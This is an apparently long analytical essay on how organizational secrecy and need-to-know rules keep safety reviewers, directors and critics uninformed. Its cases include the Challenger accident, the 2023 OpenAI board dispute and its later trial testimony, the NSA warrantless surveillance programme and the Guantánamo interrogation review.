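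Critics lost to their superiors on the last night before the launch, but NASA had been flying with damaged seals for years. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan asked why nobody responsible for safety had stopped it. In *System Effects*, she rejects the explanation that somebody hid the problem from the agency's leaders, because everyone at NASA knew about the seals and their history. People there differed from outsiders in how serious they thought the damage was, and they took that judgement from the groups working on the project.

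She calls the cause structural secrecy. An organization divides its work, each part depends on other parts for information, and the people who oversee the whole cannot see how serious a problem is. NASA held a formal, adversarial review before each flight, with four levels and open to all. Yet the senior officials and specialists who took part relied on the project groups for engineering data and analysis. When a group judged the damage acceptable, its evidence and conclusions became the basis for the next level's judgement, so the review ended up approving mistakes it was designed to catch.

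NASA's safety staff could not correct this. They got their funding and authority from the organization they were supposed to check, they had lost people and skills to budget cuts, and they could not run their own tests. An outside safety panel was more independent but inspected only at long intervals. The safety staff were told about a problem only if engineers had already classed it as serious.

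The official commission that investigated the accident put more of the blame on individuals. It described a "communication failure" and criticized managers for solving problems among themselves without reporting them upwards. NASA transferred managers or let them retire early, and it opened every level of the flight review to engineers. It also set up a new safety office, but without the direct authority the commission had called for. The safety offices at its centres still got their money from the activities they oversaw. In 2003 a piece of foam struck the shuttle Columbia and fatally damaged it. NASA had treated such debris as normal for years. The board that investigated found much the same organizational causes as in 1986.

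The second accident is good evidence that replacing gatekeepers is not enough. It is weaker evidence for the theory itself, because the Columbia board's agreement with Vaughan was not independent. She worked on the board's staff, and the board compared its findings with her earlier research.

AI companies divide their work as NASA did, and some also restrict projects with access lists. A NASA specialist from another group could at least walk into the review and ask a question, but on a closed project she would first have to learn that the review was taking place. Adding a reviewer to the access list may not restore her influence. If she can read the project team's conclusions but cannot run the model herself, she depends on the team's judgement, as the senior officials at NASA did.

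Structural secrecy is unintended exclusion that has gone on for years. The people inside the project sincerely believe that the risk is acceptable, and they have records to prove that they followed the rules. In deliberate concealment, by contrast, someone inside knows that the news is bad.

### Walls, corridors and closed doors

Jana Costas and Christopher Grey distinguish formal from informal secrecy in organizations in their book *Secrecy at Work* (2016). They compare formal secrecy, which rests on law, regulation and surveillance, to walls that keep people out and corridors that set the routes along which those inside may share what they know. A need-to-know rule does both, because it bars most employees from a project and limits whom the people on the access list may talk to.

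Costas and Grey argue that organizations restrict information without following clear principles or the needs of their work, and that the results are often irrational. This fits the uneven restrictions that insiders have described at OpenAI. If secrecy is usually this haphazard, a restriction that makes little sense is only weak evidence that someone meant to sideline a critic.

Informal secrecy has no access list. Colleagues confide in people they trust, settle a matter before the official meeting, or learn which subjects a manager avoids. Nobody has to write these rules down, so an investigator will not find them in the company's policy. A reviewer can have every file on a project and still not know that its leaders agreed on a launch date over dinner.

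Simmel saw a connection between openness and this kind of secrecy in the history of the English court, where intrigue flourished after the king had to accept constitutional advisers. The king gathered an unofficial circle alongside the ministers forced on him, and courtiers schemed to join it. The same could happen if a regulator or a board forced a company to put safety staff on its access lists. The lists would be complete and the logs would show that safety staff had opened the documents, but leaders would make the decision in conversations that excluded them. Formal access therefore helps a critic only to the extent that leaders still decide through the formal process.

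Steven Feldman raised a more basic objection to the idea that information is a source of power. In *Secrecy, Information, and Politics* (1988), he criticized researchers who treated information as a neutral commodity that one person has and another lacks. People understand a fact through what they already believe and through their relationship with whoever tells them. At NASA, for example, managers and safety officials had the facts about the seals, but after years of successful flights, they had come to see the damage as routine.

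Feldman also described secrecy as a political act and "a response to power". Subordinates may hide things from leaders, the reverse of the usual picture. A project team may conceal its doubts from executives who could cancel the project, and safety researchers may keep an unfinished finding from a manager they fear will dismiss it too early. An AI company's leaders may then know less about a danger than its internal critics do.

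His objection changes Pettigrew's explanation but does not refute it. Kenny's papers persuaded the directors partly because the directors trusted him to interpret technical facts. Even if the board had received every document in the department, the directors would still have relied on him to explain them. Critics at an AI company likewise need the chance to explain test results directly to the people who will act on them.

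### From the access list to the decision

An access restriction can affect a decision long before anyone argues about it. A safety reviewer who has never heard of a project cannot question whether to build it. If she learns of it a month before launch, only dates and precautions are left to discuss. Fleming and Spicer regard this control of the agenda as central to manipulation, and they cite research on how organizations keep issues from arising by appealing to criteria that seem objective. Need-to-know is well suited to this because an executive can avoid discussing a risk by saying it falls outside the reviewer's assigned work, without admitting that the subject is unwelcome.

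To detect this, an observer could compare three dates: when the project began, when the company committed money or made promises to customers, and when the first safety reviewer got access. If access regularly comes after the commitments, reviewers have little say in the choices that matter most. Meeting minutes would show the same pattern, with debate about how to launch but no debate about whether to launch.

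Once a decision is on the agenda, the gatekeeper can still choose the evidence. Suppose a company runs 20 safety tests on a model and six give worrying results. The project's owner passes five results to the people who decide, all of them reassuring. If he had drawn the five at random, the chance of getting no worrying result would be:

(14 × 13 × 12 × 11 × 10) ÷ (20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16) ≈ 12.9%

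This could easily happen by chance once. The probability of it happening by chance at three launches in a row, with the same numbers, is about 0.2%, so an observer who saw that could be fairly sure that the selection was not random. This check adds a little arithmetic to Pettigrew's method, and it requires access to all 20 results, not just the five. A non-random selection may still be innocent, because worrying results often need repeating before anyone trusts them, and the reassuring reports may have been ready first. Economists have also studied what a listener should conclude when someone with an interest in the outcome stays silent, which matters most for directors.

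Partial access can be almost as damaging to a critic as none. A researcher who has seen half of the evidence will get some details wrong, or warn about a flaw that the team fixed weeks ago. The team can truthfully correct her each time, and after a few corrections her colleagues stop taking her seriously. Weber described officials who had this advantage over parliament. The researcher's opponents can also tell her that she would agree if she had seen what they have seen, and she can't rebut that without seeing the same evidence.

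If need-to-know restrictions were being used to sideline an internal critic, replies to her might address what she knew rather than her argument, or rely on documents she could not open. The evidence would be stronger if the same executive denied her access and then cited her ignorance as a reason to disregard her. But people with access sometimes do know a fact that settles the matter. An independent reviewer could read the restricted material and judge whether it answers her objection, although this would not show why she was denied access.

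Critics are also weaker when they cannot tell each other what they have seen. Twenty safety researchers who may talk freely form 190 possible pairs. If the company splits them evenly among four closed projects and forbids them to discuss the work outside their own project, only 40 of those pairs may still discuss it. Two researchers on different projects may each see a model behave in the same strange way and take it for a fluke, and neither learns that there is a pattern. A rule like the one OpenAI set for conversations about Strawberry has this effect wherever critics are spread across projects.

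A sign that need-to-know restrictions are isolating critics is that several people raise the same concern without knowing about one another, and each is told that nobody else is worried. This effect cannot be separated from the security purpose of compartmentalization, which is meant to keep anyone from combining information from different projects. The same barrier that is meant to keep a spy who has broken into one project from learning about the next also keeps a safety researcher from doing so.

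The last effect is on critics who are given access. If access is a mark of importance, as Simmel's account would suggest, people who have it will want to keep it. A safety researcher admitted to a famous project works near the company's leaders and knows things her friends do not, and she may lose both by objecting too often. Weber thought monarchs controlled officials in much this way, since ambitious candidates were always ready to replace an inconvenient one, and only officials with private wealth could risk their posts. By that reasoning, an AI researcher with savings and other job offers should be harder to silence than a junior colleague whose visa depends on her employer.

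In a company where access confers status, employees would ask to join projects that their work does not require and would treat admission as a kind of promotion. People who had objected to one project would be missing from the list for the next. Critics might also grow quieter after being let in, but this sign is ambiguous, because a critic may have found that the evidence inside was better than she feared.

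### Effects are not motives

All of these effects can follow from an honest security measure, a plan to exclude someone, or a badly copied list of names. An observer who found every sign described above would know that restrictions had weakened the company's critics, but not whether anyone had intended this. Establishing intent would require evidence about particular people, such as what a project's owner wrote before drawing up the access list.

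Research on organizations rarely contains evidence of motive. Weber attributed officials' resistance to parliament to "a sure power instinct" but did not test this claim. Pettigrew came much closer, because he knew which computer Kenny wanted and had the documents Kenny sent. Even so, it is hard to tell from those documents whether Kenny was a manipulator or a sincere advocate. Investigators of an AI company usually have less evidence than Pettigrew did.

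Asking people why they imposed a restriction may not help much. *Legitimating Organizational Secrecy*, a study of companies cutting jobs, found that managers justified secrecy by appealing to their organization's working practices and values. These justifications, which whole groups of managers could come to share, helped them set aside their moral doubts. A project owner might similarly tell himself and his colleagues that need-to-know requires a short access list, until nobody remembers that he also found one reviewer tiresome. If investigators question him later, he can sincerely give the security reason, and neither his answer nor his manner would reveal that his motives were mixed.

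Another risk is that the theory can explain opposite outcomes. If a company keeps a critic out, a believer in the theory can say that it controls her through ignorance. If it lets her in and she agrees with the project, he can say that it has won her over with status. Since he can explain either outcome, a case that fits the theory doesn't confirm it. The theory is informative only when it rules something out, for instance by predicting that an owner will refuse known objectors more often than equally qualified supporters who ask for the same documents.

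## Directors who are told too little

A board of directors can fire the chief executive, so directors have more formal power than any other internal critic. But a chief executive can filter what directors hear about almost everything, including his own performance, whereas Pettigrew's gatekeeper filtered only what a board read about a computer purchase. Economists have modelled when a chief executive would want to do this, and their models can help interpret the sworn testimony about the 2023 dispute on OpenAI's board.

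### The right to decide and the power to decide

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. It argues that real authority goes to whoever has the relevant information. A board has the right to overrule any proposal, but if it knows little about the alternatives, it will usually approve what the executive recommends for fear of choosing something worse.

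In their model, the board finds out what the possible projects are worth with probability E, and the executive does so with probability e. An informed board picks the project it likes best. If only the executive is informed, he proposes his own favourite and the board approves it. The share of cases in which he in effect decides is therefore:

(1 − E) × e

If e is 0.5 and E is 0.6, the executive decides in 20% of cases. Cutting E to 0.2 doubles his share to 40%, although the board's legal powers stay the same. It also doubles the share of cases in which nothing happens because nobody knows enough to act, from 20% to 40%.

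This calculation holds e fixed, which understates the effect. An executive has more reason to study a decision when the board is less likely to overrule him, so Aghion and Tirole expect e to rise as E falls. If e rose to 0.7, he would decide in 56% of cases.

The board can benefit from this extra initiative and may sensibly leave the details to an executive whose aims are close to its own. Let α be the fraction of its best possible gain that the board can expect from the executive's favourite project. With e at 0.5, cutting E from 0.6 to 0.2 lowers the board's expected gain from 76% to 52% of the best possible if α is 0.8, and from 64% to 28% if α is 0.2. These figures leave out the time the board saves by learning less.

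Aghion and Tirole also work out when an executive would help the board to learn. He loses real authority if the board becomes informed, but he gains if it then picks a project that he likes too. β is the fraction of his own best benefit that he can expect from the board's favourite project, and he shares what he knows only if β is greater than e. An executive with e = 0.5 would inform the board if β were 0.6 but not if it were 0.4. A better-informed executive therefore needs the board to agree with him more closely before he will tell it anything.

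These results assume, for simplicity, that each side learns either everything or nothing, that the executive does not respond to financial incentives, and that an uninformed board prefers his proposal to no project at all. The last assumption is doubtful when a launch might be disastrous. Aghion and Tirole note that if some projects would harm the board's interests and the evidence can be checked, even an ignorant board can use its formal authority. It can refuse to approve anything until the executive produces evidence that rules out the harmful projects. This works only if he brings the decision to the board.

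Their article gives examples, such as how large companies delegate decisions to divisions, but no statistical test. They say only more thorough studies could provide conclusive evidence.

### Why a tough board may hear less

Directors advise and supervise the chief executive, and they do both better when they know more. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira 2005; final version 2007) shows how this gives the executive a dilemma. If he tells the board what he knows, he gets better advice, but a well-informed board also interferes more, and he values being in control.

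In a simplified version of their condition, he discloses when

A ≥ p × b

where A is the value of better advice to him, p is how much disclosure raises the chance that the board overrules him, and b is what he loses if it does. A more independent board has a higher p because its members find it easier to oppose him. Suppose A is 3 and b is 20. If telling a friendly board raises the chance of interference by 10 percentage points, disclosure costs him 2 and he speaks. If telling a tough board raises it by 25 points, disclosure costs him 5 and he keeps quiet.

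In the full model, the executive tells the board everything unless its independence exceeds a certain level, in which case he tells it nothing. Shareholders may therefore do better with a friendlier board that he will talk to. In other cases, they do best with a fully independent board even though he tells it nothing. They can also have different people advise the executive and oversee him, as some European countries do, so that his advisers cannot overrule him.

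CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Biased Boards* (2024), a summary of later work on the same problem, adds that shareholders can also encourage disclosure by giving the executive more equity, which makes him less inclined to build an empire. This remedy would have been awkward at OpenAI. Altman had told the US Senate in 2023 that he held no equity in the company, and a large stake would have given him a personal interest in its profits when his board was supposed to protect a charitable mission.

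Adams and Ferreira assume the executive either discloses the truth or says nothing, so their model covers withholding but not false statements. They also assume the board cannot punish silence, because directors often don't know what there is to tell. They concede it would be hard to test the model's predictions about how much executives share with their boards, although researchers could test some of its other predictions, such as how a board's independence varies with the benefits its executive gets from control.

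In *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (2010), Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas came closer to a test by studying American companies that had to add outside directors because of new regulations. Performance improved where outsiders could easily learn about the business and worsened where learning was hard. This shows that a board's usefulness depends on information, but not that executives were hiding it. Complicated businesses, AI laboratories especially, are hard for outsiders to understand even if the chief executive answers every question.

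### Vague reports and silence

An executive can also weaken a board by telling it something true but imprecise. Song and Thakor (2006), in *Information control, career concerns, and corporate governance*, model a chief executive who proposes ideas and controls how precise the board's information about them is. Both sides care about their reputations, so the executive sometimes makes the information less precise, and the board leans too far towards whatever the economic climate favours. The executive may also prefer less able directors in good times, but not in bad ones. Song and Thakor therefore expect weaker corporate governance during booms.

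An imprecise report can keep a board from blocking an unsafe launch even if nobody lies to the directors. For example, a board might block a launch only if it is at least 75% sure of the danger. If half of the company's planned launches are unsafe and a report is right 90% of the time, a warning means a 90% chance that the launch is unsafe, so the board can act. If the report is right only 60% of the time, a warning means a 60% chance, and the board never blocks anything. A one-page summary of a long series of safety tests could have this effect, whether its writer meant to obscure the results or just to save the directors' time.

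OpenAI's dispute took place during an AI boom, as Song and Thakor would predict, but one case is not enough to test a claim about booms in general. Testing it properly would require measuring how precisely executives inform their boards in good years and bad ones, and outsiders rarely have the data to do that.

Directors could protect themselves by treating silence as bad news. The economist Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 why this can work when listeners know that the other side has evidence and they can check what it tells them. Suppose an executive reports every safety test that a model passes and never mentions a failure. A director who knows that a model was tested can infer from his silence that it failed. But if the company tests only half of its models, 30% of tests end in failure, and she can't tell which models were tested, his silence about a model means there is only a 23% chance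 that it failed a test. If she doesn't know that the model exists, she can't infer anything from his silence about it.

For the same reason, a need-to-know rule that hides a project's existence weakens a board more than one that only restricts access to the project's files. A director who knows a file is restricted can ask what is in it and draw conclusions if nobody will tell her.

### ChatGPT and the safety approvals

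In 2022 and 2023, a nonprofit board controlled the business that built and sold OpenAI's models. By November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at the company: Altman, Greg Brockman (its president) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist). The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, were outside directors. On November 17 the board fired Altman for not being "consistently candid". He returned within five days, and Toner and McCauley then left the board.

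McCauley testified that she had thought the structure could resist pressure from investors, but that it needed leaders who kept the board informed (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). The outside directors did not depend on Altman for their careers, and their duty was to the mission. They were close to the kind of independent board that Adams and Ferreira would expect an executive to tell less.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had no advance notice and learned of the launch on Twitter. *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (Daily Journal, 2026) reports that she repeated this under oath in a deposition shown to jurors in May 2026 during *Musk v. Altman*. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, reports that Toner was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being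 very informed about things" and had concluded that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role".

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board when Altman returned, replied to Toner and McCauley in *The Economist* in May 2024, rejecting their claims about events at OpenAI. They wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. This reply does not contradict Toner's account of what the board knew, but it offers an innocent explanation, that nobody thought the launch important enough to report. ChatGPT's success surprised many people inside OpenAI, and boards commonly leave product launches to management.

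Neither version involves security. Security would have been a poor reason to keep the launch from the board anyway, because OpenAI was about to release the product publicly and directors can keep a launch date confidential. The episode supports a charge that Altman kept the board underinformed, deliberately or through carelessness, but it gives no sign that he used a need-to-know rule to do it.

More seriously, Toner also alleged on the podcast that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, which made it almost impossible for directors to know how well those processes worked. In March 2025, Keach Hagey described what appears to be one such case in *The Wall Street Journal*. Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a joint safety panel of OpenAI and Microsoft had approved three somewhat controversial features of GPT-4.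 Toner asked for proof and found that the panel had approved only one.

By this account, Toner did what Aghion and Tirole recommend to an uninformed board. She demanded evidence she could check, and she got it. If leadership had been using need-to-know to keep the truth from her, it would have been natural to refuse her the records. A false or mistaken statement works differently from an access rule, because it persuades a director that she has no reason to ask.

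Hagey also reports that, at about the same time, Microsoft had tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval. Neither Altman nor Brockman mentioned this to the outside directors during a six-hour meeting, and one director heard about it from an employee in the hallway on the way out. Again, nobody is reported to have given security as the reason. But under OpenAI's 2024 security restrictions on conversations about Strawberry, an employee on that project could not have told a director about a similar problem unless the director was also on the access list. Employees can also approach directors deliberately, as the OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner did with a memo about security.

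Some of the information directors say they lacked had nothing to do with technology. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports their concern that Altman did not disclose potential conflicts of interest. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had not told the board he owned a venture fund called the OpenAI Startup Fund. OpenAI has said that he had no personal financial interest in it. Either way, a director needs such facts to judge an executive's independence, and they would be of little use to a foreign spy.

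A secret research project would be the best place to look for a need-to-know restriction. In November 2023, Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a powerful discovery called Q*, the project later known as Strawberry. A source told The Verge that the board never received such a letter. If both reports were right, something kept the letter from reaching the board. But the letter may never have existed, and no former director is known to have complained of being denied information about Q*. Sutskever, who was both a director and a leader of the company's research, could have told the other directors about it.

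### The disputed review of GPT-4 Turbo

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of its main model, in November 2023. The dispute over it concerns the deployment safety board, the internal panel that reviewed risky releases. Mira Murati, who was OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time, testified that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip this panel. When a lawyer asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*).

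Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, one of the company's senior lawyers, and his account did not match Altman's. She then made sure the model went through the panel anyway, according to AI Directory's *Mira Murati says Sam Altman misled OpenAI safety review*. Elon Musk's lawyer Steven Molo told the court that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Murati's account contradicts that claim but supports his claim that Altman misstated the need for a review.

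Molo asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, what a nonprofit board should do about such conduct. Schizer answered that the board could not accept it, even if the model turned out to be safe, and that a chief executive has to give the board complete and reliable information. He was assuming that Molo could prove the facts, so his opinion is not further evidence for them. The Mendocino Voice reports that Schizer estimated Musk's side had paid him at least $300,000.

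Altman allegedly gave Murati a legal reason that concerned whether a review was necessary. He did not tell her that she or the panel lacked clearance to see the model. As chief technology officer, she is unlikely to have lacked access, and she found the discrepancy by asking a colleague. The outside directors were less able to do this because they saw few of OpenAI's staff and would not have known about the conversation.

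Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, reports that Murati described her criticism of Altman as "completely management related". She still supported his return in 2023 because she feared the company would fall apart, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. This makes her a more credible witness than someone who had only ever wanted him gone, but she, Altman and Kwon may still have misunderstood one another about what the lawyers had decided.

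A dispute over Toner's seat came closer to sidelining a critic. In October 2023, she published a paper that implicitly criticized OpenAI's approach to safety. Sutskever thought publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. He discussed her removal with Altman and at one point supported it, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. McCauley testified that Altman had misrepresented her view to another director, making it seem that she wanted Toner to leave. If she is right, he was trying to remove a critic by misleading the people who would vote on it, but about McCauley's opinion, which was not covered by any access restriction.

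### The new board's answer

After Altman's return, Taylor and Summers oversaw a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or security. It also found that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond.

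These findings conflict with the former directors' testimony less than the tone of the dispute suggests. The directors testified that they removed Altman for a "pattern of behavior related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Directors who believed this had lost trust in him, and McCauley spoke of "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". The summary does not examine the statements that the directors called inaccurate, so it does not settle whether their doubts were justified.

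Taylor and Summers also wrote that in six months of almost daily contact they had found Altman highly forthcoming on all relevant issues. That is useful evidence about how he treated them, but directors are poorly placed to vouch for an executive's openness because they cannot list what he left out. Adams and Ferreira would also expect an executive to tell more to directors he considers less likely to overrule him. Altman's candour towards the new board is therefore compatible with the former directors' complaints. He may also have changed his habits after losing his job over them.

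The trial did not resolve the question. Musk owns a competitor of OpenAI, and his lawyers used the former insiders' testimony to attack Altman's credibility, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes. Asked whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman answered, "I believe so." The advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Those claims were about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the judge could dismiss them whether or not Altman had misled his directors.

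None of these accounts describes an executive telling a director that she couldn't see something for security reasons. This may be partly because a director can challenge such a refusal. Delaware law, under which OpenAI's nonprofit is organized, gives directors a right to inspect a corporation's records for purposes reasonably related to their role. A refusal on security grounds would reveal that there was something to see and invite the director to invoke that right. An executive who says nothing avoids both risks. Need-to-know restrictions are better suited to excluding employees, who have no such right. This can still leave directors uninformed, because fewer employees know enough to warn them.

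### A memo for three directors

The critics imposed the clearest restriction on access to information in the dispute. In the autumn of 2023, the outside directors asked Sutskever for evidence about Altman's conduct. He wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and sent it only to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, by disappearing email. In his October 2025 deposition, he explained that he was worried about leaks, and that he had kept the memo from Altman because, if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

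Sutskever therefore kept his list of recipients short both to protect confidentiality and to exclude Altman. Many would think he was right to exclude him, since a board can hardly investigate a chief executive while sending him its evidence. Altman's defenders could answer that an executive facing a board he considers hostile might reason in the same way. But the cases differ because the directors were responsible for judging Altman's performance, and he had a duty to keep them informed.

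The secrecy made the memo less reliable. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever did not ask Kwon about the review of GPT-4 Turbo, and he did not check claims about Altman's and Brockman's earlier jobs with the people involved. When OpenAI's lawyer asked him whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety panel, he said he didn't know. At the time he had thought he knew whether Altman supported the review, but his knowledge was second-hand. He called the process that led to the firing "rushed" and the board inexperienced.

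The directors no longer depended on Altman for information, partly because they relied on Sutskever, who in turn relied on Murati. They might have confirmed or corrected the claim about GPT-4 Turbo by talking to Kwon before they acted on it, but that would also have given Altman another chance to find out what they were planning.

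## Government cases in which secrecy kept reviewers and critics out

Witnesses still disagree about what happened on OpenAI's board, and most of the company's records are private. Three older disputes inside the US government are easier to judge because outsiders eventually read the files. They concern a surveillance programme, a request for harsher interrogation methods, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer's access to atomic secrets.

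### The surveillance programme's access list

On October 4, 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to intercept international calls and emails without a court order if it had reason to think that one party belonged to al-Qaeda or a related group. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 normally required an order for such surveillance inside the United States, so the programme relied on a legal argument that the act did not bind the president in this case. Attorney General John Ashcroft first certified the programme as lawful on the day he learned of it. Bush renewed the authorization about every 45 days, and Ashcroft certified each renewal until March 2004.

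Congress later ordered a review by the inspectors general of five agencies, officials who investigate their own departments. According to their *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), Alberto Gonzales, who had been White House counsel, told them that Bush personally decided every request to give someone without an operational role access to the program. Until May 2003, only three Justice Department officials outside the FBI had access: Ashcroft, the intelligence lawyer James Baker, and John Yoo, a deputy in the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the government on what the law allows. Yoo wrote the legal opinions alone. Jay Bybee, who ran the office, never got access and learned from news reports that his deputy had done this work. The White House refused Ashcroft's request to admit his own deputy, Larry Thompson, and his chief of staff, David Ayres.

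Lawyers who already knew about the programme also had trouble seeing the opinion. According to a working draft by the NSA's inspector general, the agency's general counsel, Robert Deitz, asked David Addington, Vice President Dick Cheney's counsel, for a copy. Addington refused but read him a few paragraphs over a secure phone line. In December 2003 the inspector general and the deputy general counsel asked for the opinion at a meeting with a Justice Department official. Addington turned up unexpectedly and told them that any request had to come from the NSA's director, Michael Hayden, who never made one.

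The official reason for the secrecy was that al-Qaeda would change how it communicated if it learned of the programme. That real security need justified keeping the programme from the public. It is a much weaker reason for keeping out Bybee, Thompson and Ayres, because the NSA cleared more than 190 people in the first 30 days, including Cheney's aide Lewis Libby, and more than 500 by June 2002. If each of 500 people had a 0.1% yearly chance of leaking, adding three would raise the chance of at least one leak from 39.4% to 39.5%. Even if the three were ten times as likely to leak as the rest, it would rise only to 41.2%. The comparison is rough, because some of the 500 knew only that the programme existed, but adding three lawyers to a list that long would usually add little risk.

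Security is an even weaker explanation for withholding the opinion from Deitz, since he already knew what the NSA was doing. His deputy believed it was withheld because it was confidential legal advice to the president. That is a recognized ground for withholding a document, but its purpose isn't to keep information from al-Qaeda.

### What one lawyer missed

Yoo's first opinion on the programme, dated November 2001, had gaps that a colleague could have caught. He argued that Congress had not clearly meant to restrict the president's surveillance powers in national security matters. But the 1978 act allows surveillance without a warrant for 15 days after Congress declares war, which suggests that Congress had considered wartime and set a limit. Yoo mentioned neither this provision nor *Youngstown*, the 1952 Supreme Court case on President Truman's seizure of steel mills and a leading authority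 on presidential power in wartime. He also described some of the NSA's activities inaccurately, so his opinions did not cover what the agency was actually doing.

The Office of Legal Counsel normally has several lawyers check each opinion. The Justice Department's inspector general called it "extraordinary and inappropriate" to rely on a single lawyer. He also concluded that the White House's strict controls on access had undermined the department's ability to do its legal work.

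The events after Yoo left in May 2003 support that conclusion. The White House picked Patrick Philbin, another Justice Department lawyer, to replace him as adviser. Philbin soon noticed the missing provision and pressed for access for Jack Goldsmith, the new head of the Office of Legal Counsel. Addington made Philbin justify the request, according to the classified version of the inspectors general's report, but admitted Goldsmith in November. Goldsmith then asked for access for James Comey, the new deputy attorney general, because he expected to need help persuading the White House that the legal basis was flawed. Goldsmith wrote in his notes that Addington and Gonzales "bristle[d]" at the idea. They kept questioning whether more lawyers were necessary, but agreed to Comey's access in late January 2004.

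In March 2004, while Ashcroft was in intensive care, Comey was acting attorney general and refused to certify parts of the programme. Gonzales and Andrew Card, the White House chief of staff, took the papers to Ashcroft's hospital bed, and Ashcroft told them Comey was now the attorney general. Bush renewed the programme anyway, with Gonzales certifying it. Comey, Goldsmith and Robert Mueller, the director of the FBI, drafted resignation letters. On March 17, four months after Goldsmith got access, Bush changed or ended the activities for which the lawyers could find no legal basis. In May, Ashcroft wrote that he had been certifying the programme under a mistaken impression of what some of those activities were.

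The programme continued after the wider review, and in May Goldsmith and Philbin finished a 108-page opinion that found a different legal basis for most of it. Excluding reviewers had therefore weakened the White House's own legal position, much as Scholl's research on imposed decisions would predict.

The secrecy also hurt the programme's daily work. Most NSA operations staff could not read the authorization they were carrying out, which the agency's inspector general identified as a primary cause of two early violations. He had no access himself until August 2002. The NSA's general counsel at the time said Bush would not allow it earlier, while Hayden thought it would have been inappropriate before operations had stabilized. CIA officials complained that too few working-level analysts could use the results. The agency's lawyers had very limited access to the legal opinions, according to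 the *Report on Review of the President's Surveillance Program* (2009) by the inspectors general of the other four agencies.

The secrecy hurt people who wanted the programme to succeed, which counts against the idea that the White House designed the list to shut out critics. Nobody in the Justice Department was known to object in 2001, and the White House itself chose Philbin, who found the flaws. Not everyone thought the secrecy did harm. Gonzales said Ashcroft had called it "inconvenient" but had never suggested that it affected the quality of the advice. The NSA's lawyers and inspector general said they could oversee the programme without Yoo's opinion, although the inspector general found it "odd" to be told to run a legally questionable programme without the legal theory behind it.

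Goldsmith drew a harsher conclusion in his 2007 memoir, *The Terror Presidency*, writing that officials had guarded the opinions closely "so no one could question the legal basis for the operations". He was a party to the dispute, but he was also a conservative Bush appointee, and his notes from the time record the resistance he met. Addington, who could have answered him, did not give an interview to the inspectors general, and neither did Yoo, Card or Ashcroft.

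The exclusion of the senior lawyers was intentional, since Ashcroft asked for access for particular people and the White House refused. The record best supports the view that officials sincerely feared leaks and that, by late 2003, at least some of them also wanted to avoid a legal challenge. How much the wish to avoid a challenge mattered in 2001 is unknown.

The New York Times revealed the programme in December 2005. One of its sources, Thomas Tamm, told *Newsweek* in 2008 that he had been a lawyer in Baker's office without access to the programme. He had noticed that some surveillance applications got special treatment and that colleagues wouldn't explain why. Limiting access to a few lawyers did not prevent the leak, but Tamm's case can't establish that exclusion causes leaks, because the newspaper had spoken to nearly a dozen officials.

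### The halted review of interrogation methods

In October 2002, officers at the Guantánamo Bay detention camp asked permission to use 18 harsher interrogation methods. These included stress positions, removing prisoners' clothes, exploiting their fear of dogs, and, in the most severe category, using a wet towel and dripping water to make a prisoner believe he was suffocating. The request came with a legal opinion by the camp's lawyer, Diane Beaver, who considered the methods lawful.

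The staff of the Joint Chiefs, the country's most senior military officers, asked the armed services for comments. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into the Treatment of Detainees in U.S. Custody* (2008) describes their replies from early November. The Air Force had serious concerns about the legality of many of the methods. Army lawyers warned that some might violate the federal law against torture, and the Marine Corps warned that service members could be prosecuted. The Navy recommended a more detailed review by lawyers and policy officials from several agencies.

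Jane Dalton, a Navy captain and legal adviser to Joint Chiefs chairman Richard Myers, had her own concerns and told her staff to begin such a review. She testified that Myers came back from a meeting and said that William Haynes, the Defense Department's general counsel, wanted her to stop. She recalled that this was partly because of a worry that people would see the request and the services' analysis of it. She said it was the only time anyone had told her to stop analysing a request sent to her for review.

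Myers and Haynes told the committee that they did not recall stopping the review, but neither disputed Dalton's account. On November 27 Haynes sent Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld a one-page memo recommending 15 of the 18 methods. He did not address the services' legal objections. The only written legal opinion he later cited as a basis for his advice was Beaver's, which senior military lawyers had called "legally insufficient". Rumsfeld approved the 15 methods on December 2.

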